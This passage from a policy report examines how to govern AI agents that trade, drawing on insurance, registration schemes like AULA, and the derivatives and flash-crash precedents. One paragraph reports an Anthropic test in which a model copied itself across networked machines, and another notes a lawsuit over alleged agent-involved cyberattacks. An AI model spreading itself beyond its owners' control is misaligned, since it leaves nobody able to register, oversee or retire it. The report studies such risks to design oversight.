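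Insurance could make joining attractive if insurers charged members less. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and let insurers keep out agents without adequate controls. But insured owners may take less care, because someone else pays for their mistakes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to counter this, for example by inspecting their customers or refusing to cover risky ones. Some insurers instead set prices too low to win business.

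Trout studies the developers of the most advanced AI models, not the owners of trading agents, and expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. It has less potential to help with small losses, which make up most of what could go wrong in agents' current trade. Trout thinks companies and insurers are unlikely to reach the best arrangement on their own, and supports a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a requirement, although the company didn't fund the research.

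Exclusive access to resources is easier to offer. The FCA also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox" for experiments with AI, and the second group of firms to use it is working on projects that include agent-led payments. The firms get support from the chip company NVIDIA and access to Claude, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page. Applications rose from 132 for the first group to 199 for the second (Duncan, 2026, *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic*). Interest in AI was growing anyway, so the rise doesn't show how much the free tools mattered. An agent economy could also offer its members cheap computing, but some owners might join for the computing and still trade elsewhere.

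Public purchasing would bring in a large buyer from the start. Suppose public bodies account for 30% of the trade available to each seller and all join the economy at once. In the open version, this share passes the 25% tipping point when joining costs 0.05, but not the 75% tipping point when joining costs 0.15. In the closed version, it isn't enough at either cost. In practice, the effect would be uneven, because public bodies buy a lot of software and medical supplies but very few holidays. A supplier could also use a certified agent for public contracts and a cheaper one for everything else.

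### A ban on unregistered agents

A government could also ban businesses from dealing with unregistered agents. If it could enforce the ban, owners would have to join or stop trading, so the economy wouldn't need to reach a tipping point by persuasion. A ban would also deal with the whaling problem, since traders could no longer leave and still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

Compulsory membership could trap everyone in an economy whose rules do more harm than good. Designers could no longer tell from low take-up that something was wrong, because everyone would have to join even if the rules were bad. Certificates would also become less useful for comparing agents, because they could no longer show that a seller is unusually careful, only that its agent meets the legal minimum.

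Enforcement would be difficult as well. A shop can't refuse unregistered agents if it can't recognise them, and Amazon complained that it couldn't tell Perplexity's shopping assistant from a person. Owners could also move their agents' trade abroad. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want international agreements that leave no safe havens for misaligned agents.

A ban might be easier to justify if it covered only work that can seriously harm people outside the deal. For example, a mortgage lender might have to use registered agents for flood reports. Requiring them for a two-cent price query could cost more than the query and protect almost nobody.

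## Can rules be added after the economy has grown?

Agents are already trading, and nobody has announced a separate economy for them, so most rules for their trade would have to be added late. Late rules can work. Derivatives dealers and US stock exchanges both adopted major new rules long after their markets had grown, though both did so after a crash. Some features of a designed economy would also be much harder to add late than others.

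### The case for acting first

Once a market is running, people make investments that depend on its existing rules. Suppose a surveying firm spends $200,000 on software that lets its agent sell flood reports without naming the agent's owner. If a later rule requires the owner's name, some of that money is wasted, so the firm has a reason to lobby against the rule. The same rule would have cost the firm very little before it wrote the software.

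Agents' speed is another reason to start early. Tomašev and colleagues want guardrails in place in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which often leaves people no time to step in.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, add an argument about records. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register every AI agent that does anything of consequence. It would work roughly as follows:

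1. The owner registers the agent, and a founding document records who created it and what authority they gave it.
2. The owner signs a machine-readable contract that limits what the agent may do.
3. Before each significant act, a program compares the act with the contract and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.
4. When the agent deals with another firm, it presents proof of its registration and authority, which the other firm's software checks.

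An agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts. Blycha and colleagues also argue that requiring registration from the start covers more agents than imposing it later. The share of registered agents falls while owners can deploy agents without registering them, and AULA prevents less harm when that share is low.

This second argument is weaker for ordinary agents, because owners replace their software. Suppose a rule added late covers only new agents, and owners retire a tenth of the remaining old ones each month. After a year, 28% of the old agents would be left, and after two years, 8%.

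The case for setting rules early is stronger for agents that nobody is looking after. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers. The test made breaking in trivially easy, and an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. Such a copy would have no owner to register or retire it.

### Refusing unregistered agents

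AULA relies on participants to refuse unregistered agents, much as a bank won't open an account for a customer who won't show identification. A firm can adopt this rule without waiting for a law or for its trading partners. Each firm that does so gives its partners a reason to register their own agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks have already begun blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised.

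The refusal rule also weakens the case for acting quickly, since a firm could start refusing unregistered agents in 2030 instead of 2026, though it would probably have more trade to lose by then. While few agents are registered, a firm that refuses the rest turns away most of its potential customers, like an early member of a closed economy that is far below the tipping point.

Blycha and colleagues concede that a determined participant could still operate outside the system. AULA would also be unfinished if a government made it compulsory in 2026. The researchers are running simulations to compare the harm agents cause with and without AULA, but they don't yet have results. They haven't settled some basic details, such as whether the body that runs the register may also run the systems that enforce agents' contracts.

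### The case for waiting

Designers don't yet know which trades will matter. Someone designing rules in late 2025 around the trade on x402 would have spent a lot of effort on purchases of meme tokens, which other kinds of spending soon replaced.

Early rules may also protect existing companies. If the first safety test assumes that agents run on a large cloud provider's computers, a newcomer with a cheaper method may fail for reasons that have little to do with safety. The companies that passed would have no reason to ask for a better test.

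Meanwhile, a small market can do only a little harm. The agents that Hodge could identify on x402 spent so little that even a total collapse would have cost less than many ordinary business failures. Existing law also covers some of the harm. Blycha and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that English private law can generally deal with accidental harm from AI. The taskforce left open how liability works when agents act on their own over many steps, or when several AI systems contribute to the damage.

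### Collingridge's dilemma

Both cases can be right, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, but people don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

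In another passage, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Collingridge calls late change "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". His wording is milder than some citations of the dilemma, which treat late control as hopeless.

He also suggested ways to make it less so. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected several of these, including keeping a range of technical options open and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. It is also easier to change course with many small units than with a few large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. For agents, this would favour several registers that a shop can switch between over a single one built into every shop's software.

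### Derivatives after 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In an interest rate swap, one firm might pay another a fixed rate and receive a variable one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms traded many derivatives directly with each other ("over the counter") instead of on an exchange. If one firm failed, the other could lose what it was owed.

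A clearing house reduces this risk. After the two firms agree on a swap, each has a contract with the clearing house instead of with the other, and both put up collateral. If one fails, the clearing house can use that firm's collateral to help pay the other.

The insurer AIG had reportedly sold uncleared credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on more than $440 billion of bonds. When AIG couldn't meet its obligations, the US government rescued it with over $180 billion. Firms also couldn't tell how exposed their trading partners were, so they became wary of dealing with each other and trading dried up. This account comes from *Clearing Requirement Determination Under Section 2(h) of the CEA* (2012), by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

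After several years of pressing dealers to process their trades better, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began encouraging them in 2008 to set up a clearing house for credit default swaps. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that all standardised contracts should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC the power to require this. The commission adopted its first requirement in November 2012 by a vote of 5 to 0 (CFTC, 2012), and the first firms had to comply in March 2013, about four and a half years after the worst of the crisis.

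Clearing became much more common:

| Share of outstanding contracts cleared | Early figure | Later figure | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate derivatives | 24% (2009) | 62% (2017) | at least 64.9% |
| Credit default swaps | at least 5% (mid-2010) | at least 23% (mid-2016) | at least 54.0% |

The 2009 and 2017 figures are from the Financial Stability Board's *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018). The 2010 and 2016 figures for credit default swaps are from the Bank for International Settlements' *Central clearing predominates in OTC interest rate derivatives markets* (2016), and the 2025 figures are from *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) by ISDA, the industry's trade association. These sources may use slightly different methods. Figures given as "at least" are estimates that correct for double counting,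 which occurs because two dealers that clear a trade with each other both report it. Without the correction, the shares at the end of 2025 were 78.8% and 70.2%.

The American requirement only partly explains the use of central clearing for swaps. LCH, a London clearing house, said it was already clearing about 60% of the interest rate swap market when the CFTC wrote its rule. The regulator began with contracts that clearing houses already handled widely, because methods for managing their risk existed.

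Requiring firms to use clearing houses still seems to have mattered. By 2019 firms cleared almost all the contracts they were required to clear, according to BIS's *OTC derivatives*. In mid-2016 less than 2% of foreign exchange and equity derivatives were with clearing houses. BIS attributes this partly to the fact that many of them didn't have to be cleared.

Waiting didn't stop the rules from favouring large firms. Most traders reach a clearing house through an intermediary. The Financial Stability Board found that five bank-affiliated firms held over 80% of the collateral clients posted for cleared interest rate swaps in the US, the UK and Japan. Smaller clients faced high fixed costs, and some had trouble getting access to clearing.

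### Share trading after 1987 and 2010

US stock exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash. By 2010 the lowest trigger was a 10% fall in a day, and the flash crash of 6 May didn't set it off, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and quickly rebounded (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Approves Rules Related to 'Flash Crash'*, 2012). At its lowest it was down nearly 1,000 points, but it closed down only 346 (HousingWire, *SEC Approves Circuit Breakers*). Some individual shares fell very sharply. Nearly 21,000 trades were cancelled, the largest group of them in exchange-traded funds (PLANSPONSOR, *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers*, 2010).

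The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, already had authority over the exchanges' rules, so it didn't need a new law. Its staff asked the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to propose a remedy, according to the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*. They proposed one on 18 May, and the SEC approved it on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. The rule required every exchange to pause trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In September the SEC extended it to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds.

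The SEC did not approve a more lasting replacement until 31 May 2012. The new plan, called "limit up-limit down", blocks trades in a share outside a set price band. The SEC also lowered the three market-wide triggers from falls of 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%. Both changes were due to start as one-year pilots in February 2013 (Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*), and the SEC (2012) tied the end of the trigger pilot to the end of the price-band pilot.

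The 1988 rule was in place well before the 2010 flash crash, but it was based on movements in the whole market, and the worst trouble was in individual shares. An agent economy with rules from its first day could have the same problem, because its designers would be guessing what its first crash would look like. They would need good initial rules and a quick way to revise them.

### Could regulators do the same for agents?

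Both reforms worked through intermediaries that regulators could find. A few large banks dealt in most swaps, and share trades went through exchanges and brokers. Agents' trade has intermediaries too. Card networks carry some of it, facilitators handle x402 payments, and Circle issues the stablecoin that most of those payments use. A regulator could attach conditions to these companies' services. But one agent can send tokens to another without a facilitator, and traders who wanted to avoid a rule would be most likely to do so.

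The SEC could make every US exchange pause at the same time, but no single authority covers the cards, stablecoins and foreign platforms that agents use. Reid and colleagues point out that no central body governs agents that meet on open public infrastructure. Blycha and colleagues report that Reid's team also found that there is no forum for agreeing on a network-wide halt, and that an operator that ordered one might not have legal protection.

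Governments can still use existing law after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one on Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The suit came fairly quickly and needed no new statute, but a lawsuit against one developer can't set trading rules for thousands of other firms.

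Having enough time to act is the hardest condition to meet. Nobody could have written a new rule during the flash crash, so exchanges limited the damage by cancelling trades afterwards. A card company can often reverse an agent's purchase, but a public blockchain usually has no operator who can do that. A purchase of data can't be fully undone once the buyer has used the data to approve a mortgage.

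Slow lawmaking is a problem too. If agents' trade doubled every year, it would grow more than twentyfold before a rule that took as long as the clearing requirement came into force. The two financial markets are encouraging examples partly because they eventually got rules, so they can't show how often a market causes harm and nobody agrees on a remedy.

### A middle course

A government could have regulators and companies add identity, records and spending limits to the payment systems agents already use, and keep closed pilots for the riskiest work. Existing systems could take on some properties of a designed economy quite easily:

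| Property | Could existing systems add it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each agent | Yes | Shops and payment companies have to check the names |
| Records of what an agent did | Yes, from the day recording starts | Nobody can reliably recreate the earlier ones |
| Spending limits | Yes, for each agent or account | An owner can spread spending over many accounts |
| Deposits against bad work | Yes, through an escrow service | Someone has to judge disputes |
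| A halt to all agents' trade | Only in part | No authority covers every payment system |
| Limits on money leaving agents' markets | Probably not | Agents already use money that people use |
| A separate currency | Probably not | Sellers already have customers who pay in dollars |

Spending limits and identity checks work best together. If each agent can spend $1,000 a day and an owner can run a hundred unidentified agents, the owner can spend $100,000 a day. A payment company that knew who owned the agents could apply one limit to all of them, though the owner could still open accounts with another company.

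Governments already have some of the systems they would need. Blycha and colleagues note that the EU's digital identity wallet can carry a verified claim that one person has authority to act for another, and that a draft law in Vietnam would link software to its owner's electronic identity. No national system yet verifies AI agents. The EU also keeps a register of "high-risk" AI systems, but it probably leaves out most agents.

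Legislators could shorten the delay by granting authority before they know which rules they will need. After 2008, the CFTC waited about two years for the power to require clearing, then took two more to use it. The SEC already had the powers it needed in 2010 and acted in five weeks. A law passed now could let a regulator order halts or require deposits once agents' trade reached a certain size, leaving small markets free of rules they don't need. The regulator might misuse the power or set the threshold badly, but correcting a threshold should be easier than passing a new law during a crisis.

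A separate currency is different because it takes away something people already have. If a government replaced $10 million of agents' dollar stablecoins with credits and let users exchange only $100,000 a day in total, cashing out all the credits would take 100 days. A seller with wages to pay would want a higher price in credits than in dollars, or would refuse credits. To keep the credits in use, the government would have to stop agents from paying in dollars at every shop that already accepts dollars.

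A closed pilot avoids this problem because its members agree to the exchange limit before they earn anything. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents for higher-risk sectors may first need testing in a sealed environment, while agents for low-risk sectors may not. A hospital could have agents order medicines from simulated suppliers, then let them place small real orders with a pharmacist's approval.

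Such a pilot could catch an agent that confuses two doses, but it would be much less likely to catch a shortage that starts when agents at a thousand hospitals all react to the same price rise. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. So even after passing the pilot, the hospital's agents would still need spending limits and someone with the power to stop them.
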